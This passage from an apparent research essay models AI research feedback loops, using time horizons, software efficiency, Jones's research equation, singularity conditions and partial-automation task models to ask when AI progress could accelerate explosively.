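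We have no good reason to treat either axis as the true scale of capability. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. If each extra hour were an equal gain in capability, this release would have added more than the whole earlier history of AI, as Lewis notes. Counting doublings makes the step look ordinary, but doublings aren't equal gains either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold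 gains.

### What the two measures have done lately

By early 2026 METR was running short of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. Its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

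The November results were weaker on tasks that required judgment. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Real work may be harder still for AI systems. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds four times in five, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the benchmark figures are themselves estimates from the Epoch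 index and some tasks people give agents at work may be impossible for anyone. But gaps this large are a good reason not to read "27 hours" as the length of task a system can complete in ordinary work.

The capability index has also been rising faster, at least at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to this summary, capability has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

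"Twice as fast" here means twice as many points a year. The earlier trend of 0.55 units a year is roughly 15 points a year on Epoch's present scale. By the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, adding 15 points takes about ten times as much computing power, or equally large gains in algorithms. Thirty points a year would then be equivalent to multiplying computing power by 100 every year instead of by 10.

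### Efficiency, and an explosion of labour

Many modellers avoid these problems by letting *A* stand for software efficiency, which doubles when the same result takes half the computing power. This scale has a true zero and doesn't require modellers to measure intelligence.

The measurements are still uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, triples every year. Estimates for the whole development process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Few figures exist for the computing power that went into models released since 2024, so recent progress is especially hard to judge. The rate may also depend on model size, since one study found that pretraining efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

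Efficiency also leaves out how able each AI worker is. In the models Ord discusses, AI systems can already do research as well as people, and the amount of AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If efficiency rises a thousandfold, the same chips can do a thousand times as much work, but each worker is no more able. Ord calls this a *labour explosion*. He regards it as a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that brought greater gains. A model of a real intelligence explosion would have to include that option, and he considers its absence an important gap in the literature.

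How much it matters that the model ignores intelligence depends on how many extra workers one better worker is worth. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, from older studies of different tasks, that one point on the Epoch index is worth 16% to 35% more AI workers. A tenfold gain in efficiency can be used either to run ten times as many workers of the same ability or to train workers about 15 points better, which by this estimate is worth roughly 9 to 90 times as many workers. Ignoring intelligence hardly matters at the low end of that range, but at the high end the labour explosion model leaves out most of the effect.

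*Effective compute* is the efficiency of the algorithms multiplied by the computing power spent on training. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold. Effective compute predicts scores on the Epoch index well across a huge range, so it is useful for forecasting. It is less useful for isolating the feedback loop, because a company can also raise it by buying more chips. Ord also doubts that today's kinds of AI system would become good at everything, even with unlimited effective compute. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks that a computer can mark, and performance may level off on other tasks.

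### The share of research that AI does

A more direct measure is the fraction of AI research that AI systems can already do. This captures the loop itself instead of something that might drive it. OpenAI has begun to publish such figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). In its November count, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) points out that the results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs AI models.

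An overall share therefore depends on which tasks are counted and how much weight each one gets. It can also rise because researchers give agents more of the work that agents are good at. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with the company's measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

A share of tasks also stops at 100%, so it can never have a singularity. Equal increases in it have unequal effects. Going from 50% to 51% removes one-fiftieth of the remaining human work, while going from 98% to 99% removes half. Modellers who start from a time horizon have to convert it into a share of tasks, which takes further assumptions about what research consists of.

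### When research accelerates and the economy does not

All of these measures treat capability as one thing. Cunningham and colleagues split it into *narrow* capability, which helps improve algorithms, and *broad* capability, which raises economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research, so broad capability doesn't appear in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency.

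The growth rate of broad capability equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency times an elasticity, the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% gain in efficiency. Suppose efficiency growth rises from 10% to 20% a year while the elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Growth in broad capability then slows from 5% to 4% a year, even though AI research is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticity could fall if AI surpasses people at optimising algorithms but lacks the data to master other practical work. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

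Some evidence supports such a split. Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Slow adoption could explain that equally well, and the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so progress on checkable work may be carrying over to other work.

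Cunningham and colleagues admit that the clean division is a strong simplification. A purely narrow acceleration is plausible only if AI research consists mostly of checkable work, such as making a program run faster. Choosing a research direction or designing a good evaluation takes judgment that is harder to check, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI models designed. If research depends heavily on such judgment, the loop also needs some of the broad capability, and weak judgment would hold back AI research as well as the rest of the economy.

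## Writing the feedback loop as an equation and reading its growth

A model of the feedback loop needs a rule that gives the speed of progress at each level of capability. Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. A simple rule that allows slowing, steady and explosive growth is a power law:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*<sup>*p*</sup>

The left-hand side is the amount *A* gains per year at a given moment. The constant *k* sets the pace. The exponent *p* measures the strength of the feedback. When *A* is 1% higher, progress is about *p*% faster. The three versions of Bostrom's fraction, with recalcitrance rising, constant and falling, correspond to *p* = 0, 1 and 2.

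### Solving the power law

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *k* · *A*<sup>*p*−1</sup>. As *A* rises, the growth rate falls if *p* is below 1, stays the same if *p* is 1, and rises if *p* is above 1. To get the whole curve, start at *A* = 1, so that *k* is the initial growth rate. If *p* is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential *A* = e<sup>*kt*</sup>. Otherwise it is

*A* = [1 − (*p* − 1) · *k* · *t*]<sup>−1/(*p*−1)</sup>

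With *p* below 1, the bracket grows steadily and *A* rises as a power of time. *A* grows linearly if *p* is 0, as the square of time if *p* is 0.5, and as the tenth power of time if *p* is 0.9. Growth never stops, but every growing exponential eventually overtakes it.

When *p* is above 1, the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at time 1/((*p* − 1) · *k*). *A* becomes infinite at that time, which is the finite-time singularity. If growth starts at 10% a year, the singularity comes after 10 years for *p* = 2, 20 years for *p* = 1.5 and 100 years for *p* = 1.1.

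When *p* is only slightly above 1, growth stays close to exponential for a long time, even though economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case of this equation because it requires *p* to be exactly 1. With *p* = 1.01 and the same initial growth rate of 10%, the singularity is a thousand years away. After a century *A* is about 38,000, compared with 22,000 for the pure exponential, a small difference after so much growth. We therefore can't predict much about the next few decades from knowing that *p* is above 1 unless we also know by how much.

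Real progress won't follow a power law exactly, but a modeller can work with a lower or upper bound on the feedback, provided the bound holds at every level *A* will pass through. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses a standard comparison argument. If progress is always at least as fast as *k* · *A*<sup>*p*</sup> for some *p* above 1, then *A* becomes infinite no later than the time the formula gives. If progress is never faster than a power law with *p* at or below 1, and the multiplier *k* stays bounded, there is no singularity.

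### Jones's research equation

The power law leaves open where *p* comes from. Most recent models derive it from the equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of technology in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> · *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

*A* is the level of technology and *R* is research effort, the combined input to research. For Jones, *R* was the number of human researchers. The equation has three parameters.

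*Delta* (*δ*) is the productivity of research. Doubling it makes everything happen twice as fast and leaves the shape of the curve alone.

*Lambda* (*λ*), the duplication parameter, is the percentage by which progress speeds up when parallel research effort rises by 1%. If *λ* is 1, ten equal teams progress ten times as fast as one. If *λ* is 0.5, they progress only about 3.2 times as fast, because they repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect.

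*Beta* (*β*), the difficulty parameter, describes how ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by *A* gives a growth rate of *δ* · *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> / *A*<sup>*β*</sup>. If technology improves a hundredfold while research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls tenfold when *β* is 0.5 and a hundredfold when *β* is 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

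With a constant number of researchers, Jones's equation is a power law with *p* = 1 − *β*. Since *β* is positive, *p* is below 1 and growth slows down. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by the growing number of people who work on it. For the growth rate to stay constant, *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> has to rise as fast as *A*<sup>*β*</sup>, and this happens when

*λ* × (growth rate of *R*) = *β* × (growth rate of *A*)

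The ratio *λ*/*β*, called the *return to research* or *r*, is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort grows at a steady 40% a year and software efficiency at a steady 60%, *r* is 1.5. In steady growth, *r* is also the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. This relation let Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from two growth rates.

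### Letting software do the research

Now suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed amount of computing power *C*. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to efficiency, *R* = *C* · *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · (*C* · *A*)<sup>*λ*</sup> · *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> = *δ* · *C*<sup>*λ*</sup> · *A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

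This is the power law again, with *k* = *δ* · *C*<sup>*λ*</sup> and

*p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Better software adds researchers, which raises *p* by *λ*, while the growing difficulty of research lowers it by *β*. So *p* exceeds 1 exactly when *λ* exceeds *β*, which is the same as *r* exceeding 1. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling of efficiency, and therefore more than one further doubling of research effort. When *r* is below 1, each round produces a smaller gain than the one before, and growth slows even though no person is delaying the loop.

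Neither *A* nor *C* appears in the condition *r* > 1. Buying more chips raises *k* and brings every date forward, but it cannot turn a fading process into an explosive one. The threshold also does not lie at a particular level of capability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using its own number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When that number is below 1, the effects of each improvement weaken from one development cycle to the next.

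The weak point of this derivation is the step *R* = *C* · *A*. It treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. The step also ignores the chips that experiments need, and it assumes that every improvement reaches the AI researchers without the delay of training a new model. Each of these omissions makes an explosion look easier than it is. But the model describes only a labour explosion, so it also leaves out any gain from more intelligent AI, which makes an explosion look harder.

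Papers differ in what they mean by *r*. Tadepalli uses it for returns of the *λ*/*β* kind, as here, but Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both versions have their threshold at 1, so the difference is easy to miss, but away from 1 they give different answers. With *λ* = 1 and a first doubling that lasts one year, *r* = 2 gives a singularity after 2 years if *r* is the exponent and after about 3.4 years if it is the return to research. The gap is larger for *r* = 0.5, where a thousandfold improvement takes about 75 years if *r* is the exponent and about 1,000 years if it is the return.

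### How the doubling times change

Doubling times show the effect of *r* most clearly. Each doubling of *A* multiplies its growth rate by 2<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>*β*−*λ*</sup> times as long as the last. The table below assumes that the first doubling takes one year and that *λ* = 1, so *β* = 1/*r*.

| Return to research *r* | Exponent *p* | First four doublings (years) | Ten doublings | Singularity |
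|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 years | none |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1, 1.19, 1.41, 1.68 | 25 years | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years | none |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 1, 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

At *r* = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, which is linear growth. At *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. The doubling times then form a convergent geometric series, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 1/(1 − 2<sup>−1/6</sup>), or about 9.2 years. At *r* = 2 they take 1/(1 − 2<sup>−1/2</sup>), or about 3.4 years.

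The rows for 0.8 and 1.2 lie on opposite sides of the threshold, but their second doublings take 1.19 and 0.89 years, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. The total time for ten doublings differs by a factor of about four, and the gap keeps widening after that.

The length of the first doubling also matters, because all the times in the row scale with it. If AI researchers were so numerous at the start that the first doubling took one month, *r* = 0.8 would give a thousandfold improvement in about two years. That is sooner than with *r* = 2 and a first doubling of one year. Progress can therefore be very fast even when the return to research is below 1 and self-sustaining acceleration is ruled out.

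The date of a singularity depends on the separate values of *λ* and *β*, not just on their ratio. If *r* stays at 2 but *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.25, each doubling takes 16% less time than the last instead of 29% less, and the singularity comes after 6.3 years. With *λ* = 0.3 it takes about ten years. All these versions fit the same history of steady growth before automation, because a modeller can estimate only the ratio from steady growth. Past data may therefore show whether AI progress would explode after full automation, but not whether the singularity would take three years or ten.

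Tadepalli adds that the ratio is preferable because the level of technology has no natural unit. Suppose *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, and someone records *A*² instead of *A*. Then *β* becomes 0.25 and *p* falls from 1.5 to 1.25, though nothing in the world has changed. AI labour also responds half as strongly to *A*² as to *A*, since *A*² has to quadruple for the number of AI researchers to double. Tadepalli multiplies *λ*/*β* by the strength of this response, which gives 2 on both scales. *λ*/*β* alone is enough only when *A* is measured so that AI labour rises in proportion to it.

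### Singularities without a power law

Nothing guarantees that the speed of progress is a power of *A*. Ord therefore replaces the power law with an arbitrary function:

d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*)

The test for a singularity is then a matter of adding up travel times. If a car moves at 50 kilometres an hour, each kilometre takes 1/50 of an hour. In the same way, if *A* is rising at speed *f*(*A*), a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). The time needed to climb from the starting level *A*<sub>0</sub> all the way to infinity is the sum of these small times:

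*T* = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity

If the integral is finite, *A* becomes infinite at time *T*. Otherwise, *A* may still grow without limit, but it stays finite at every time. Ord calls this test the blow-up condition. Jafari and colleagues use the mathematical name, the Osgood condition, for the version that rules out a singularity, where the integral is infinite. For the power law, with *A* starting at 1, the integral is 1/((*p* − 1) · *k*) when *p* is above 1 and infinite otherwise, as before.

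The function must also stay above zero. If it falls to zero at some level, progress stops there. If research instead slowed and took an extra decade to get from one level to another, the integral would be ten years larger but still finite, so the singularity would come ten years later.

In the power-law family, super-exponential growth and a singularity always occur together. The general condition shows that they can come apart. Take

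d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A* · log *A*

The growth rate is *k* · log *A*, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(*A* log *A*) is log(log *A*), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so *A* is finite at every time and there is no singularity. Writing *u* for log *A* turns the equation into d*u*/d*t* = *k* · *u*, so the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially and *A* grows as the exponential of an exponential. If the logarithm doubles every year, *A* is squared every year. Starting from 10, it has more than a thousand digits after ten years.

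Ord thinks this form could arise in practice. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of *A* because they benefit from one another's results, then multiplying the number of researchers by their productivity gives *A* log *A*. Kurzweil also preferred this equation, partly because it avoids infinity. But it only just avoids a singularity, since raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 would produce one. Ord also concedes that even slight duplication or rising difficulty could destroy this kind of growth. The equation therefore looks fragile as an account of smooth, instantaneous feedback, and Ord takes this kind of growth seriously mainly because each cycle of the feedback loop takes time.

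A singularity also does not imply fast growth beforehand. Let d*A*/d*t* = e<sup>*A*</sup>, with time in years and *A* starting at zero. The integral of e<sup>−*A*</sup> from zero to infinity is 1, so *A* becomes infinite after one year. One second before the year is up, *A* is only about 17.

### What measurements over a limited range can show

The integral runs to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of *f*, these measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

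A numerical example shows how serious this is. Suppose researchers record the growth rate while *A* rises from 100 to 1,000, and find that it rises from 50% to 75% a year. A power law with *p* = 1.176 fits these data. So does a multiple of *A* log *A*. Over the whole measured range the two formulas never differ by more than about 2%, far less than the error in any existing measure of AI progress. Beyond it they separate:

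| Level of *A* | Power law, *p* = 1.176 | Multiple of *A* log *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 1 million | 9.1 years | 10.1 years |
| 1 billion | 10.7 years | 13.9 years |
| Infinity | 11.4 years | never |

When the power law reaches infinity, the other curve is at about 7 million. A third formula could match both curves up to 1,000 and then level off because research hits a bottleneck.

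The opposite mistake is also possible. In the example d*A*/d*t* = e<sup>*A*</sup>, the percentage growth rate falls for the first seven and a half months. Anyone who measured the feedback in that period would find that a 1% rise in *A* sped up progress by less than 1%, and would conclude that the process was fading, even though *A* would become infinite within five months of the period's end.

Rising growth rates alone are also weak evidence of a singularity. Ord imagines an intelligence measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, *A* grows roughly as e<sup>0.05*t*²</sup>, with *t* in months, which is super-exponential but, unlike a hyperbola, has no singularity.

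These examples count against the test that Jafari and colleagues propose. They want AI companies to plot the logarithm of the speed of progress against the logarithm of capability and track the slope, which estimates *p*. A slope that stays above 1 while no resource is running short would be evidence of a runaway, and a slope at or below 1 would rule one out. Their theorem is correct, but it requires the slope to stay on one side of 1 at all higher levels of capability, which nobody can observe in advance. They also wrongly state that the slope does not depend on how the benchmarks are scaled. For example, if d*A*/d*t* = *A*², the slope is 2 everywhere. Adding 10 to every value of *A*, as a benchmark with a different zero point might, changes the slope to 4 at the point where *A* was 10.

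Ord still counts a measured slope above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also check whether the slope has been rising or falling, and how far the time for one turn of the loop can shrink. That seems the right weight to give these measurements. They are also more useful for near-term questions than for the question of infinity. In the example above, the two formulas agree to within three weeks on when *A* reaches 1,000, and differ by only a year on when it reaches 1 million. Someone planning for the next thousandfold improvement can therefore learn a good deal from a fitted curve, whichever formula is true.

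### Multiplying along a loop and adding the loops

Jones's equation contains two routes from better software to faster progress. Better software makes further ideas easier or harder to find, and it supplies more researchers. Real AI development has more routes than this, and Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule for combining them. Draw an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that it directly affects, and label the arrow with its elasticity. Then:

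1. Follow every path that leads from the software level *A* to the speed of its own growth, d*A*/d*t*.
2. Multiply the elasticities along each path.
3. Add the products together.
4. Compare the total with 1.

The total is the percentage by which progress speeds up when *A* rises by 1%, counting every route by which *A* affects progress. If outside inputs stay constant, the growth rate rises when the total is above 1, stays the same when it is exactly 1 (exponential growth), and falls when it is below 1.

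For fully automated research, the rule gives the same *p* as before. The direct path has elasticity 1 − *β*. The path through the AI researchers has elasticity 1 from software to research effort and *λ* from research effort to progress, so its overall elasticity is their product, *λ*. Adding the two paths gives *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

The rule is more useful when the links are less simple. Suppose that *β* is 0.7, so the direct path contributes 0.3, and that 1% better algorithms raise AI capability by 0.8%, while 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The path through capability then contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 0.7, and growth slows down. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that 1% more capability speeds up research by 1%, this path's contribution rises to 0.8 and the total to 1.1. Growth then accelerates, although neither path is strong enough to cause this alone.

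A feedback path can also run through other organisations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several research groups and finds that sharing improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single group is. A company that measured only its own loop would miss this.

The condition that Cunningham and colleagues use for their estimates, in which a product of three elasticities has to exceed 1, is the same rule in another form. Let capability affect progress by raising research effort. The rule then requires

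(1 − *β*) + *λ* × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

Subtracting 1 − *β* from both sides and dividing by *β* leaves

(*λ*/*β*) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The first factor is the return to research, *r*. If AI does all the research and its labour is proportional to software efficiency, the other two factors multiply to 1, and the condition reduces to *r* > 1. If AI adds less than that to research effort, *r* has to be higher. If the product of the other two factors is 0.5, for example, the threshold for *r* is 2. Dividing by *β* is valid only while *β* is positive. If ideas became easier to find as software improved, the direct path alone would cause acceleration.

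Addition works only if *A* is the only quantity that builds up over time. If AI revenue pays for more chips, or progress in one field of research helps another, several quantities build up together and the calculation needs a matrix of elasticities instead of a sum. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for that case, which again compares the combined strength of the loops with diminishing returns.

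The total also applies only to the present moment, because elasticities can fall as *A* rises, as they did in the example of writing and reviewing code. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that relies on two algorithms and needs the sum of the compute each one uses. AI helps to improve only one of them. Suppose each algorithm uses half the compute at first, and the path through the one AI helps to improve contributes 0.8 to the total. Once that algorithm is nine times as efficient as the other, it uses only a tenth of the compute, and the path contributes only 0.16 if its other links stay the same. An acceleration that depended on this path would end long before AI ran out of ways to improve the algorithm.

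## Modelling research that is only partly automated

The condition *r* > 1 for fully automated research rests on the doubtful assumption that enough first-year students could replace an expert such as Alec Radford. The duplication parameter *λ* doesn't correct for this, because it applies to total research labour and so reduces the students' contribution no more than that of the one expert they supposedly equal. The problem is worse for AI, because a company can run a million copies of the same system, and if one copy can't judge which experiments are worth running, a million may not be able to either.

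Models of partial automation therefore usually divide research into tasks and let AI do only some of them.

### Research as a list of tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied a model of automation in the production of goods to research. They noted that they had already handed over parts of their own work, such as analysing data and solving equations, to machines. In their model, research requires every task on a long list, and the tasks are complements. People can do all of them, and machines can do some.

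Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, proposes testing how strongly tasks limit one another by checking whether progress explodes when machines become vastly better at one important task. Inverting a single large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime. Computers have improved that task by many orders of magnitude, but progress in economics has not exploded.

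To turn this into a formula, let *α* be the share of research tasks that AI can do, *L* the number of human researchers, *X* the amount of AI labour in human equivalents, and *σ* the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With AI labour spread evenly over the automated tasks and people spread evenly over the rest, research effort is

*R* = [*α*<sup>1/*σ*</sup> · *X*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *α*)<sup>1/*σ*</sup> · *L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

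Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because *σ* stays the same whatever the values of *X* and *L*. It is easier to read at *σ* = 0.5, where it becomes

1/*R* = *α*²/*X* + (1 − *α*)²/*L*

The left-hand side is the time one unit of research takes. The right-hand side adds the time for the automated tasks to the time for the human ones, as in Amdahl's law. The formula holds as long as each automated task gets more labour than each human one. If AI labour is scarcer than that, some people help with the automated tasks, and research effort is *L* + *X*.

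### The cap on research output

When *σ* is below 1 and AI labour becomes unlimited, the term with *X* vanishes and leaves a cap:

*R*<sub>max</sub> = *L* / (1 − *α*)<sup>1/(1−*σ*)</sup>

Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (*σ* = 0), the cap is 10 times the human-only output, because all the researchers move to the remaining tenth of the tasks and each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. At *σ* = 0.5 the exponent is 2 and the cap is 100. At *σ* = 0.61 the exponent is 1/0.39, or about 2.56, and the cap is about 367. The table shows how quickly research effort approaches these caps as AI labour grows.

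| AI labour, as a multiple of human staff | Research effort at *σ* = 0 | At *σ* = 0.5 | At *σ* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | 55 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 93 | 207 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99 | 315 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 | 367 |

At *σ* = 0.61, going from 10 to 100 times the human staff raises research effort sixfold, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 times raises it by only 50%.

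These caps are higher than the simplest version of Amdahl's law suggests. In the earlier example of 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of review, infinitely fast coding gave a speed-up of five. If four-fifths of the staff were coders and they all moved to review, five times as many reviewers would finish in 4 hours instead of 20, and the speed-up would be 25. The model assumes that the coders are as good at reviewing as the original reviewers.

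The cap depends strongly on *σ*, which nobody has measured for AI systems and human researchers. Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation in the whole economy and allows a range from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, automating 90% of tasks gives a cap of about 760,000, which is hardly a limit. Benjamin Jones favours a value near 0.5, citing estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But those estimates come from differences among the people doing the research, and AI may combine with people differently.

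If 0.5 is about right, the share of tasks that AI does matters more than how well it does each one. Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. Benjamin Jones calculates that making them infinitely productive at the tasks they already do would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.25. For a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over about half of the tasks that people now do, however well it does them. If it takes over 80% of them, machines need to become only about ten times as productive to achieve the same speed-up.

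### One round of automation, or a new round every year

Suppose AI automates half of all research tasks and then no more. At *σ* = 0.5, research effort can rise at most fourfold. Progress speeds up, but ideas keep getting harder to find and the human staff is no larger, so the growth rate falls again. Aghion and colleagues find that one round of automation leaves technology permanently more advanced than it would have been, but has no lasting effect on its growth rate.

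The result changes if automation continues. Suppose AI takes over 10% of the remaining human tasks every year while the number of researchers stays fixed. The number of people per remaining task then rises by 11% a year, and at *σ* = 0.5 the cap on research effort rises by 23% a year. In Jones's equation, steady growth in research effort keeps technology growing exponentially. Continuing automation can therefore sustain exponential growth without a growing research workforce.

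Once a task is automated, its performance also starts to improve as fast as machines do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a study of the US economy, Jones and Tonetti (2026) conclude that this has historically been the main benefit of automation. They find that, task by task, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's.

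Partial automation does not produce an explosion while *σ* is below 1 and the pace of automation is set outside the model. Aghion and colleagues get a singularity in that case only once machines do every research task. They treat the pace as given because they did not know what determines it, but in an intelligence explosion, AI progress would determine it.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli completes the feedback loop by letting the software level *A* raise both the share of tasks that AI can do (*capability*) and the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies (*efficiency*). A 1% rise in *A* raises AI labour by *η*% and cuts the human-only share of tasks by *μ*%. With *μ* = 0.5, a fourfold rise in *A* halves the share of tasks that still need people. Research effort then enters Jones's equation as before.

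In that equation, the growth rate of *A* is *δ* · *R*<sup>*λ*</sup>/*A*<sup>*β*</sup>, so that rate keeps rising only if *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> grows faster than *A*<sup>*β*</sup>. The proof uses two upper bounds on *R*.

Research effort cannot exceed the total labour available, *L* + *X*. With fixed staff and chips, this total eventually grows like *A*<sup>*η*</sup>. If *λη* is less than *β*, growth must slow down, however many tasks AI learns to do, because automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more thinly.

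The tasks left to humans also cap research effort, and this cap grows like *A*<sup>*μ*/(1−*σ*)</sup>. If *λμ*/(1 − *σ*) is less than *β*, growth slows however efficient the software becomes, because people can't keep up with their remaining tasks.

These limits show that both conditions are necessary. Together the conditions are also sufficient, because in the long run *R* grows in proportion to whichever limit grows more slowly. If that limit grows like *A*<sup>*m*</sup>, the model reduces to the power law, with *p* = 1 + *λm* − *β*. The model then has a finite-time singularity exactly when *λm* exceeds *β*.

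Dividing by *β* gives the conditions in the form that Tadepalli estimates:

- efficiency return: *λη*/*β* > 1
- capability return: *λμ*/[(1 − *σ*) · *β*] > 1

The efficiency condition is the earlier condition *r* > 1, with the software level measured by the AI labour it yields, while the capability condition is new. With *λ* = *β* = 1, *σ* = 0.5, *η* = 1.5 and *μ* = 0.4, each doubling of *A* multiplies AI labour by 2.8 but multiplies the cap set by the human tasks by only 1.7. The cap would have to double to offset the greater difficulty of research, so growth eventually slows, although a model with a single kind of researcher would predict an explosion. If *μ* is 0.6 instead, each doubling of *A* multiplies the cap by 2.3, and growth accelerates.

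In this model, an explosion does not require full automation. People always keep some tasks, and whether an explosion occurs depends on how fast their share of the tasks shrinks. This makes the model easier to test, because that share is already shrinking, whereas nobody can yet observe fully automated research.

### Turning time horizons into a share of research

No public list shows every task in AI research and whether AI can do it. Tadepalli infers the share from METR's time horizons, using these assumptions:

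1. The difficulty of a task is the time that a skilled person needs for it.
2. AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none above it.
3. Tasks count in proportion to the working time they take.
4. Above four hours, the share of working time in tasks longer than *T* falls as *T*<sup>−*k*</sup>, a pattern called a Pareto tail.

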